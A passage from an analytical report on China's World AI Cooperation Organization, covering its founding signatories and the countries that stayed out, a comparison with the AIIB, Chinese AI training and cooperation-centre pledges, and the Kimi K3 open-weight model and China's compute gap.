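Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania on 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo, ambassadors in Beijing signed for most of the others, and a chargé d'affaires, who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence, signed for Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). So many signatures at the end of the month may mean that July was the deadline for becoming a founding member.

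This makes 37 countries, one fewer than Guo's 38. The original 29 already include China, so the missing country is most likely another signatory that has received little publicity.

China's announcement of the signing named only five other countries. Together, the announcement and other reports identify 31 of the 38 countries.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
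| East and Southeast Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central Asia, South Asia and the Middle East | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Iran |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

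Cambodia, Myanmar, Kenya, Ethiopia and Cameroon appear only in AI-assisted summaries, so they are less certain than the others. If the Reuters breakdown is right, the missing founders from 16 July are five African countries and one Asian country.

### How much the membership is worth

WAICO has made a respectable start in membership numbers, with 38 countries, about a fifth of the UN's 193. They come from four continents and include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, each among the largest economies in its region. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Chatham House, 2026) describes all 29 original members as countries of the Global South, though the label hardly fits Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

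By a rough calculation from IMF estimates for 2025, the 31 identified members produce about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, and China accounts for about two-thirds of that. The United States, the European Union, Japan and India have not joined, and together they produce about half of world output.

The gap is even wider in AI. China is the only identified member whose companies build models close to the frontier. Russia has its own language models, and Malaysia has become an important site for data centres, many of which serve American cloud companies. Most other members mainly use AI that others have developed, and they have good reasons to want a say in how companies supply it. But for now, a WAICO rule for developers of the most capable systems would apply almost only to Chinese companies, so the organisation could do little about frontier risk unless Beijing used it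 to restrain its own industry.

Many members already belonged to groups in which China has a leading role. The overlap is greatest with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that China founded with Russia and four Central Asian states. All ten of its members except India have signed the WAICO agreement. Seven of the ten countries generally counted as full members of BRICS have signed, as have at least six of its partner countries, including Malaysia and Vietnam. Altogether, 16 of the 31 identified signatories are full members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation or members or partners of BRICS.

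Joining WAICO did not require these 16 countries to change direction much. The other 15 are more useful as evidence of China's appeal, but their circumstances vary. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar are more loosely tied to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, as partners. Venezuela, Myanmar and Sudan are under various Western sanctions and have fewer alternatives than most. Oman, Kenya, Senegal, Serbia and Georgia could have stayed out without losing access to Western technology, so their decisions to join are stronger evidence of China's appeal.

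The motives members have stated mostly concern access to AI technology and research. Oman's undersecretary for communications, Ali Amer Al Shidhani, expected membership to strengthen the country's AI capabilities and give it the latest technology and research. *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that he also wanted Oman to help develop international governance frameworks. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called at the Shanghai conference for practical results, such as broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. These aims are sensible, but they mean that some members may lose interest if WAICO produces meetings and guidelines without much equipment.

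Kazakhstan has gone further than most. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in creating WAICO, predicted that it could become a leading international institution for AI and, according to Caixin Global, offered to host its regional office for Central Asia. Hosting would cost Kazakhstan some money and tie its government's reputation to WAICO's success, so the offer is better evidence that the country is following China's lead than its signature alone.

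### Members that also work with the United States

Kazakhstan has not chosen China over the United States, however. In November 2025, around the time Tokayev visited Washington, it announced a deal worth about $2 billion for AI chips from the American company Nvidia. It appears to want both American hardware and a prominent place in a Chinese-led institution, which WAICO's assurance about third parties allows.

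Brazil has similar ties. It adheres to the OECD's AI principles and, like Indonesia, is a candidate for OECD membership. The United States has also designated Brazil, Pakistan and Kenya as major non-NATO allies, a status that brings military and financial privileges but no promise of defence. Several founders therefore have formal ties to the United States, although, as India's World notes, none is strongly Western-aligned.

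Georgia, for example, signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in September 2024, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States signed it the same month, under President Biden. Less than two years later, Georgia also signed the WAICO agreement. The two treaties do not obviously conflict, since the convention concerns rights and the WAICO agreement appears to impose few duties of any kind.

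Al Shidhani described Oman's policy as presenting its views at technology forums "in both the East and the West". Many signatories seem to share this attitude. It is reasonable for a small or middle-sized country because it can take training from China and chips from the United States, and drop whichever offer gets worse. But this approach does not give China the lasting relationship with a follower that Fang and Zhang had in mind.

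### The countries that stayed out

India's absence does the most damage to China's claim to speak for the developing world. India is the world's most populous country and, as India's World notes, the only founding member of BRICS outside WAICO. It sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference at the level of joint secretary, a senior civil-service rank, but did not sign.

The explanations for why India did not join come from commentators, not from an official Indian statement. India's World points to concern about Chinese influence over critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) adds that India is trying to build its own AI capabilities while strengthening its technology partnerships with the United States and other advanced economies. It also acknowledges that joining would have given India a seat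 in the discussions. Indian companies have been less cautious and already use Chinese open-weight models to reduce costs, even though their government has not joined the organization.

Neither Japan nor any EU member state is among the identified signatories. Japan and the EU do not seem to have given formal reasons, but both have backed a different treaty, the Council of Europe convention. Japan signed it in February 2025, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, two months before the WAICO ceremony (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU also has its own AI Act, which sets requirements according to a system's risk. Georgia has signed both treaties, so the European absence probably reflects distrust of a Chinese-led organisation more than any legal obstacle.

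Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the Gulf's main investors in AI, do not appear among the identified members either. Both have ambitious plans for data centres that depend on advanced American chips, which they need Washington's permission to obtain. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) appeared alongside a headline that the United States had relaxed its chip restrictions for the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. Dependence on American chips gives both governments an obvious motive for staying out of WAICO, although neither has publicly explained its decision. If that is their motive, American control of advanced chips still limits which states China can recruit, even among those willing to trade with it.

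Seven of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have signed. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines do not appear on any of the partial lists of signatories. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the Shanghai conference and welcomed Chinese participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on cross-border crime. Thailand seems willing to cooperate with China on AI even though it is not on the lists, so attendance at the conference is a poor guide to which countries will join the organisation.

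### Comparison with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China has attracted rich democracies to a new institution before. In October 2013, Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends for projects such as railways and power grids. The Obama administration discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea soon did the same. Japan and the United States stayed out.

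| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to signing | October 2013 to June 2015 | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Founding members | 57 | 38 |
| Close US allies among the founders | Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia, South Korea and others | None among the 31 identified |
| China's financial commitment | About $29.8 billion of $100 billion in capital | No figure announced |
| China's share of the votes | About 26 per cent at the start | Not disclosed |

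The biggest difference between WAICO and the AIIB is money. China had to pay about $6 billion into the bank, a fifth of its subscription, and guaranteed the rest. For WAICO, it has promised 5,000 training places and other help to developing countries, but has not announced a contribution to the organisation's own budget. By Kindleberger's standard that a leader contributes more than its share, the AIIB was a much more serious undertaking.

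China also accepted more visible terms at the bank, whose public founding articles stated how many votes each member had and what majority each kind of decision needed. Major decisions required three-quarters of the votes, so China could block them with its 26 per cent, and other members knew this when they joined. The bank also adopted lending rules similar to the World Bank's, which made it easier for European governments to defend their decision at home. WAICO's rules may turn out to be equally reasonable, but a cautious government has less information with which to judge them.

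India joined the AIIB as a founder and became its second-largest shareholder, despite a long border dispute with China. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were also founders. A general refusal to join Chinese-led institutions therefore cannot explain why these three countries are absent from WAICO. Relations between China and India have worsened since 2015, particularly after the fatal border clash of 2020, and governments now treat AI as more sensitive than loans for roads.

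The comparison with the AIIB is somewhat unfair to WAICO. A bank can offer its members loans, contracts and a return on their capital, so even a country that distrusts China has a material reason to join. An organisation for training and standards has less to offer. WAICO also went from proposal to signing in about a year, while the AIIB took twenty months. The AIIB's agreement took effect six months after it was signed, and WAICO's members have until January 2027 to match that.

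Joining the AIIB also did not make its members follow China in other matters. Britain was the first large Western country to join, and it did so because the bank's rules suited it. Five years later, it decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks because it considered the company's technology a security risk. The AIIB had public rules and a large Chinese contribution, yet it produced only limited loyalty, so a signature on the WAICO agreement should not by itself count as strong evidence that a country will follow China.

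### Joining, resisting or ignoring it

In a 2025 editorial, the journal Nature urged all countries to join WAICO, before any had done so. The general case for joining is good, because rules are easier to change before they settle, and a China-led body whose members included Japan or Germany would find it harder to adopt standards that served only Chinese companies or ignored individual rights. The AIIB gives this argument some support, since it combined wide membership with fairly orthodox lending rules. But the case depends on members having real influence, which outsiders cannot judge without knowing how the Council votes.

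Michael Caster, who leads the China programme at the freedom of expression group Article 19, takes almost the opposite view. In his contribution to the CEIAS collection, he warns that WAICO could normalise China's approach to AI governance, in which each state decides how to control information within its borders, with little regard for international human rights law. Caster thinks WAICO could do this without replacing any existing forum. It can bring officials together, train them and help set standards, and those officials can then promote the same ideas in more influential bodies. He calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe, because a European state has lent the project early legitimacy.

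Caster's account of how ideas about government spread is plausible, because training courses and committees do influence officials over time, often more than declarations do. But it is still a prediction, because WAICO has not yet trained anybody or issued a standard. Caster also regards China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective for now. Some members, such as Belarus and Iran, controlled information tightly long before they signed and needed little encouragement from China. A better test of his warning will be whether countries such as Brazil, Kenya or Senegal change their laws or their votes at the UN.

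On the evidence so far, Blablová sees WAICO as a "container" for AI activities that China already carries out with individual countries, and she suspects that people have misread it by treating it mainly as a rule-making body. Xi's announcements in Shanghai support this view, since the training, regional cooperation centres and Mazu weather-warning system all continue or extend existing Chinese programmes. The three lines of work reported by CCTV also fit her description. She thinks China may gain a wider range of partners, regular support for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI, while having little direct effect on the principles of governance. Norms might then spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure, without anyone negotiating them.

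Of these readings, Blablová's fits the known facts best, but WAICO could become more than a container. A permanent Secretariat would let China consult dozens of governments before each UN meeting, which separate bilateral programmes do not. Before the signing, Basu expected China to use WAICO to build an initial consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN. If all 38 members voted together, they would make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, which is short of a majority but a useful base for a resolution on a subject to which most other countries have paid little attention.

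India's World quotes a related interpretation from Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, who calls China's strategy "selective shaping". He argues that Beijing concentrates on technical standards, capacity-building and coalitions of developing countries, where it has an advantage, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance. This would explain why WAICO's announced functions include standards and open source but no inspection of developers. It also suggests that China could achieve its own aims while leaving much of AI governance without a leader.

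Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India told Outlook Business that WAICO could give developing countries technical capabilities quickly and without Western regulatory demands, but might lock them into systems they could not easily replace. He advises members to press for genuine technology transfer, access to open-weight models and rights over their own data. Members have more bargaining power now than they will later, because China still needs ratifications and wants many more members. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership vastly, mostly within the Global South.

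The July signatures made only part of Basu's May 2026 findings out of date. Basu also observed that many developing countries were open to China's state-centred approach but still valued human rights safeguards, and preferred to deal with China, the EU and the United States at once. Nothing the members have done since July contradicts this. WAICO has given China a group of governments willing to attend meetings and perhaps to vote with it, but none is yet known to have changed a law, paid a contribution or turned down an American offer because of its membership.

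## Training places, cooperation centres and money for developing countries

China was training foreign officials in AI before WAICO existed, and WAICO may one day manage those programmes. Most of this work is capacity-building, which means giving training, equipment, models and advice to countries that lack the means to develop or use AI. It can help show whether China is willing to bear costs, because some of Beijing's promises include specific numbers.

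### The UN resolution and the Group of Friends

China laid the diplomatic groundwork with *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution it sponsored and the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. Yao counts 143 member states, about three-quarters of the UN's membership, as co-sponsors or supporters. The Assembly resolved to narrow the gap between countries that can develop and use AI and those that cannot. It encouraged governments to train people, exchange policies, set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms". The resolution excludes military AI.

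The Assembly also asked for more financing, but it named no sum and created no fund. Even the report it requested from the Secretary-General had to be produced within existing resources. The Assembly appealed for help first to developed countries and then to developing countries "in a position to do so". China counts itself as a developing country, so this wording treats its contributions as voluntary.

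Beijing made concessions to get a text that everybody could accept. The resolution refers several times to respect for human rights, a term absent from the following year's Action Plan. The word "sovereignty" does not appear in the resolution, although Basu describes it as connecting AI with national sovereignty. But one paragraph calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which serves China because it can quote the paragraph against American export controls.

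Five months later, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A group of friends is an informal circle of UN members with a shared interest, and joining one creates no legal duties. More than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, sent representatives to the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. A meeting on 5 May 2026 drew more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026).

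At that meeting, China's UN ambassador said the group had held four open meetings, and that three workshops in China had brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). The third workshop, in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries. A fourth, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was planned with the UN's economic and social department for the end of May 2026. This work is useful but small in scale, and most of the group's members can have sent only a few people.

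### The offers since 2025

The largest set of promises came at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) announced training places, regional centres and wider use of the Mazu weather-warning system, each over five years. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued their cooperation plan.

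| Offer | Date | Size | Recipients | Cost announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China-Laos centre | 23 February 2025 | One centre | Laos | No |
| AI training and seminars | 17 July 2026 | 5,000 places over five years | Developing countries | No |
| AI application cooperation centres | 17 July 2026 | Centres with six regional groups | ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | No |
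| Mazu weather warnings | 17 July 2026 | 30 countries over five years | Not named | No |
| Cooperation plan | 17 July 2026 | Eight areas of work | Mainly developing countries | No |
| Support for APEC projects | 19 November 2026 | $20 million | APEC's 21 economies | $20 million, not only for AI |

Xi's new promise on Mazu, which Fortune (2026) reported as access for 30 countries, is hard to interpret. By April 2026, seven countries already had the full system and more than 40 had a cloud version. If Xi meant cloud access, China had passed the target before he set it. If he meant full installation, the number of countries with the full system would more than quadruple, which would be a serious commitment.

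The cooperation plan's eight initiatives cover better data, wider access to computing power, open-source sharing, applications, training, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. The commission published the plan with ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). The plan also provides for international industrial cooperation platforms, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026), so it covers both business deals and help for poorer countries.

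The $20 million for APEC is the only sum of money in the table. Xi promised it to the forum's leaders in Shenzhen for "practical cooperation" in general, as Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi chairs APEC meeting, calls for building Asia-Pacific community*. APEC works on trade, energy, food security and many other areas, so AI may receive only a small part of the money. The full amount is less than a seventh of what Tencent plans to invest in cloud services in Saudi Arabia.

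### What 5,000 training places amount to

If 5,000 training places were spread evenly over five years and a hundred countries, each country could send ten people a year. That would be enough to give a small country's digital ministry a core of trained staff by 2031, but it would hardly affect a country the size of Nigeria or Indonesia.

It is still a large increase on the work of the Group of Friends, whose first three workshops in China reached fewer than 200 people in total. With classes of about 20, China would need to run about 50 courses a year.

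The 5,000 AI training places are few compared with China's other foreign training. Zhou (2025), in *Training helps to empower Global South*, reports that China's aid agency planned more than 2,000 programmes for over 50,000 participants in 2025, on subjects from railways to farming. At 1,000 a year, the AI places would be 2 per cent of that total. The agency also promised developing countries 100,000 training and study places over five years. Xi did not specify whether these include the 5,000 AI places. If they do, the AI pledge changes the subjects China teaches without increasing its spending.

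In September 2024 Xi promised Africa 60,000 training places, mainly for women and young people (*Xi*, Shanghai Municipal Government, 2024). By a follow-up meeting in June 2025, more than 10,000 Africans had received professional training, according to KBC's *FOCAC Changsha meeting showcases concrete gains in China-Africa strategic partnership*. China therefore seems to deliver on promises of this kind, which makes the AI pledge more credible.

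Japan has set a much higher target for AI training. In August 2025 its prime minister announced a plan to train 30,000 people for the AI industry in Africa within three years, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Human Resource Development in Africa*. That averages 10,000 a year for one continent, ten times China's yearly figure for the whole developing world, though Japan's economy is less than a quarter the size of China's.

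The two figures cover different kinds of training, though. Japan works through African universities and relies on an introductory data science course, which can reach many students cheaply. China usually flies its trainees in, houses them and takes them to visit companies. The ministry expects only 500 of Japan's 30,000 trainees to become "core AI professionals", or about 170 a year. Japan's plan still makes it hard to describe 5,000 places as more than China's share, even though it is not ten times as valuable as China's plan.

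Companies also make large training commitments. Huawei signed an agreement with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times Xi's global figure.

### A fortnight in Shanghai

China's science ministry hosted a course from 11 to 25 April 2026 that illustrates what a training place may involve. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program on AI* (2026) describes 21 participants from 12 developing countries, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Kenya, Ethiopia and Rwanda. The course had 18 lecturers, almost one per participant, a generous ratio that China would find hard to maintain for 1,000 people a year.

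The lectures ranged from steelmaking, hospitals and seismic surveys to machine vision and technical standards. A dean from Fudan University's School of Marxism discussed AI and China's model of governance. Of the 17 lecturers the centre names, five came from companies: the phone maker OPPO, TikTok's owner ByteDance, the model developer MiniMax, the network equipment maker FiberHome and the software firm Midu. The class visited the financial technology company Ant Group and an industrial supplier. All the companies in the programme were Chinese.

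The part on safety and governance had two main speakers, one on digital change in public administration and the other on information management. Neither subject has much to do with testing powerful models or preparing for their misuse, so officials probably did not learn how to assess a frontier system before their ministry bought it.

The organisers do not appear to have measured results. They report that participants gained a deeper awareness of China's AI industry and governance, and that several wanted to work with Chinese institutions on research and training. A proper evaluation would go beyond these end-of-course impressions and establish what the 21 participants had built, bought or changed a year later.

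The nearest thing to an evaluation is a survey of Chinese aid training in general. A research institute under China's commerce ministry surveyed more than 1,400 participants from 32 countries and regions. About 76 per cent said the training had significantly improved their knowledge or skills, and about 75 per cent found what they had learned highly applicable at home. These answers are encouraging, but participants were rating training provided by their host, and the survey did not compare them with similar people who had not attended.

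Joseph Njane, a Kenyan railway training officer, took a three-week course in China in 2019 and an online one three years later, then put the materials on a system that all his colleagues can use. Training like this can reach many more people than those who take the courses. It also helped Kenya run a railway that Chinese companies had built.

### The cooperation centres

Three of the six regional centres in Xi's July 2026 speech were already under way. The BRICS centre opened in Shanghai in January 2025. In May 2025 China invited members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) to build a centre together, according to Xinhua's *China invites SCO member states to jointly build AI application center* (2025). By June 2026 a China-SCO centre had a director, Pan Jingyu, who met the SCO's secretary-general in Beijing, according to the SCO's *SCO Secretary General meets with the Director of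 the China-SCO Cooperation Center* (2026). The third is the ASEAN centre in Nanning, in southern China.

China promised the African Union, Arab and Latin American centres more recently. China and the African Union have signed a memorandum on science and technology that covers joint research, technology transfer and researcher exchanges, but China does not appear to have announced a site, budget or opening date for an African AI centre. Many of the countries with the least computing power are in Africa, so this centre would be the best test of China's generosity.

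The Nanning centre is the most developed of the six. Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025) dates the official start of construction to 18 September 2025, while VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, reports that a first phase of nearly eight square kilometres had begun operating in June. The centre is the size of a business district and works like one, helping capable Chinese companies reach customers in Southeast Asia, promoting AI in farming, health care and finance, and training people. By the end of 2025 it had signed 51 projects in China and 16 in ASEAN countries, so about three-quarters were in China.

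*Guangxi emerges as regional hub for AI growth* (Liu and Shi, 2025) quotes a Guangxi official as saying that a related innovation centre in Nanning was meant to turn "the Guangxi experience into an ASEAN solution". The centre runs projects with universities in Laos and Thailand and hosts their students. China has set up a second ASEAN centre, in Beijing, for industrial innovation.

Guangxi and the Lao government signed the agreement for their AI cooperation centre on 23 February 2025 in Vientiane, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Laos Build AI Innovation Cooperation Center*. They are using it to develop LaoAI, a language model trained on Lao texts, which few commercial developers would build because Lao has so few speakers. Guangxi also planned similar centres across ASEAN to help countries build models under their own control.

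Yao dates the official release of LaoAI to September 2025. A month later, a Lao official described a prototype still on trial, according to The Star's *Laos launches pioneering national AI system to fuel digital economy* (2025). These were probably the same system, in which case the release was the start of a test. Laos did much of the work. Its National Library, publishers and schools helped collect the texts, and university staff helped with teaching material. A country that gains such experience may be able to build the next version with less help.

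### Aid, sales and why a leader may want both

Mazu, a storm-warning system, is the closest to pure aid. Its warnings save lives whether or not the country ever buys Chinese technology, and a weather service is a poor way to sell that technology. General courses for officials are also mostly aid, though they provide some advertising for the companies that give lectures.

The BRICS centre leans towards promoting Chinese business. Its enterprise committee's first product, in July 2025, was a guide for AI companies expanding abroad (China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025)). China has far more AI companies ready to expand than any other BRICS member, though the guide may also help Brazilian or Indian firms. The Nanning project is likewise mainly for trade promotion, though it includes a training programme.

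Chinese accounts tend to blur the difference between public and private goods. A Fudan researcher writing for the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, presents China's "AI+" International Cooperation Initiative of September 2025 as an international public good. The examples include mines in Tajikistan and urban security systems in Pakistan. Yao's list of AI public goods includes self-driving trucks at the British port of Felixstowe and a reporting tool for the drug company AstraZeneca. By economists' definition, these are private goods. Counting them as aid makes China's contribution look much larger than it is.

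Commercial motives do not disqualify China from leading. In hegemonic stability theory, a leader is expected to gain from what it pays for. The United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan after the Second World War, and Europeans spent much of it on American goods. The aid was easier to defend in Congress because it helped American exporters as well as the recipients. A programme that benefits nobody at home is easy to cut when money is short.

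Training can also give China influence that lasts longer than a sale. Jing Guoqing, a railway engineer at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Zhou that foreign engineers who know Chinese standards trust Chinese companies more and feel more confident about adopting those standards. China would make a real gain in leadership if officials who took a two-week course in Shanghai later wrote Chinese technical standards into their own countries' rules, because those countries would then be following China as well as buying its products.

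Recipients risk learning to use only one supplier's technology. Yao's team recognises this and says good cooperation should go beyond buying equipment, gaining access to platforms and attending short courses, and should leave partner countries with their own computing facilities, data management and safety testing. The LaoAI project partly meets this standard, but most of the 5,000 training places will not if they resemble the April course.

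### Why recipients take part

Many officials take these courses because China is a good place to learn about AI. Mazibuko, a South African official, joined 29 others from 16 countries on a 20-day BRICS course in Xiamen, Hefei and Beijing in 2024. She told China Daily (2024) that she saw "a huge opportunity" because she was interested in developments in China, especially in AI.

Governments speak more about benefits that last after a visit ends. As co-chair of the Group of Friends, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to Zambia's UN Mission (2026). ASEAN's secretary-general welcomed the new centre in Beijing because it would train officials, company employees and students. He said the region needed such joint platforms to spread the benefits of digital change (ASEAN, 2026).

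The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) records more specific wishes from guests at a Shanghai forum in July 2026. Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, praised China's open approach and wanted no country left at the margins of governance. Sam Sethserey, a senior Cambodian official, wanted spending to go to national priorities and produce measurable results. Another Cambodian, the researcher Chuor Porchourng, said that infrastructure, training data free of cultural bias, and good local content were missing. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, from a Senegalese university, thought developing countries most needed to become better negotiators.

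The speakers' complaints are more informative than their thanks, because speakers at a Chinese event have reason to be polite. A short course can improve skills and perhaps bargaining, but it cannot supply the missing infrastructure. None of the speakers said they took the training because they agreed with China's ideas about governance, although the Cambodian official's emphasis on sovereignty is close to those ideas. Their remarks fit Basu's view that countries accept help selectively, without endorsing the donor's wider programme.

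### Is China paying more than its share?

China has not published what a training place costs, what it spends on each centre or how much of that spending comes from companies and provincial governments. It also has not given a price for installing Mazu in a new country, and the cooperation plan has no budget. Without these figures, nobody outside the Chinese government can calculate the total.

If each training place costs $10,000 in flights, lodging and teaching, which is a guess and probably high for a fortnight, the 5,000 places would cost $50 million, or $10 million a year. By comparison, China had to pay about $6 billion into the AIIB. Even at five times the assumed cost, the training would be a minor expense for a government of China's size.

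The centres could cost far more, especially if China gives them computing power and lets partners use it for free. But the best-documented centre is in China and helps Chinese firms find customers, which suggests that much of the money would probably count as industrial policy.

China therefore passes only a weak form of this test. It pays for some things that benefit its companies little, above all weather warnings, and it has a record of keeping its training promises. It has not shown that it will pay more than its share, and Japan's plan for Africa suggests that a smaller economy can promise more. None of these programmes requires China to accept limits on its own AI developers, which would demand more of it than spending money.

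China could improve the result by publishing a multi-year budget for the African centre, where commercial returns are likely to be lowest, and by letting recipients spend Chinese money on equipment and models from any country. But Beijing has little reason to do more at present, because the United States is offering less and even a modest Chinese programme can therefore earn a good deal of goodwill. At the start of 2026, the United States left several international bodies, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build digital skills.

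## Chinese models, chips and computing power

Training courses and cooperation centres are worth more if the country offering them can also supply good AI. On 16 July 2026, the day governments signed the WAICO agreement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The model came close to the best American systems, and anyone can now download it. China is much weaker in compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, which limits how much of its AI it can deliver to other countries.

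### Kimi K3 at its launch and since

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the largest open-weight language model available, ahead of DeepSeek V4 with 1.6 trillion. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, K3 contains 896 specialised parts and activates 16 of them for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. This reduces the amount of calculation, but the computer still needs enough memory to hold all the parts.

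Kimi K3 did well in outside rankings. It scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and came fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. On the Vals Index, Chatham House found only two of Anthropic's Claude models above it in August. Moonshot acknowledged in its technical report that K3 was still slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company's test-by-test comparisons deserve less weight because it sometimes ran different models with different supporting software, according to Notes by Lex, a technical blog.

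Those rankings are now out of date. By December 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the best open-weight models were again some months behind. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures the gap in cyber skills. In October the best open-weight model in that field was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Half a year matters little to a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer farmers' questions, but more to an army or a research laboratory.

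K3 is also not as cheap as Chinese models are reputed to be. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, between three and four times the price of its earlier model K2.6. Chatham House describes this as much cheaper per output token than the leading American models, but K3 uses a lot of tokens. At launch it could only reason at maximum effort, and it used more than 13,000 reasoning tokens on one simple drawing. NeuronFeed reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost per task at $0.94, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8.

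### What a downloadable model offers a poorer country

K3's open weights probably matter more to a poorer country than Moonshot's prices. A closed model runs on its owner's servers, so the owner sets the price, decides which requests to refuse and can end the service. Almost anyone with a modern rack of AI chips can run K3 and charge others for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3*. Moonshot also published some of the software it uses to run K3 at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. A telephone company in Nairobi could offer K3 in competition with Moonshot, keep its customers' data in Kenya and train the model further on Swahili. Its copy would still work if Moonshot went bankrupt or China and Kenya fell out.

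American policy has made this independence more attractive. In the CEIAS collection, Blablová writes that Washington's confusing and rapidly changing rules, including export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, might make China look like the more predictable partner.

Running the model still costs money. K3 stores its parameters in a compressed format that uses about half a byte for each, so the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 gigabytes of memory. One copy of K3 would need at least ten of these chips, and more in practice, because their memory must also hold the text being processed. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, the chips alone would cost $200,000 or more. A university or ministry could afford that, and smaller Chinese models run on much cheaper machines. Serving a whole country would take many copies,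 and at that scale a shortage of chips begins to matter.

### How many people use Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen models have reached nearly one billion downloads, according to Chatham House. The figure shows that developers around the world know the models and find them worth trying, but it is a poor measure of how many people use them. A company may download the same model every time it starts a new server, or download it once and serve a million customers. The total also cannot fall when people stop using the models.

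OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, gives better evidence of use. Evli, a Finnish fund manager, cites Bloomberg figures showing that the share of Chinese models there rose from around 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare prices and switch easily. A bank with a long contract for Claude would normally buy from Anthropic or a large cloud company, so it would not appear in the data. The rapid rise also suggests that Chinese developers could lose these customers just as fast.

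ByteDance's Doubao assistant has 345 million monthly users in China. They give ByteDance experience and income but have no bearing on China's standing abroad. Downloads and OpenRouter traffic don't show how many governments use Chinese models, and choosing Qwen as a product doesn't mean that a government supports Chinese leadership of AI governance.

### The gap in computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates China's shortage of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

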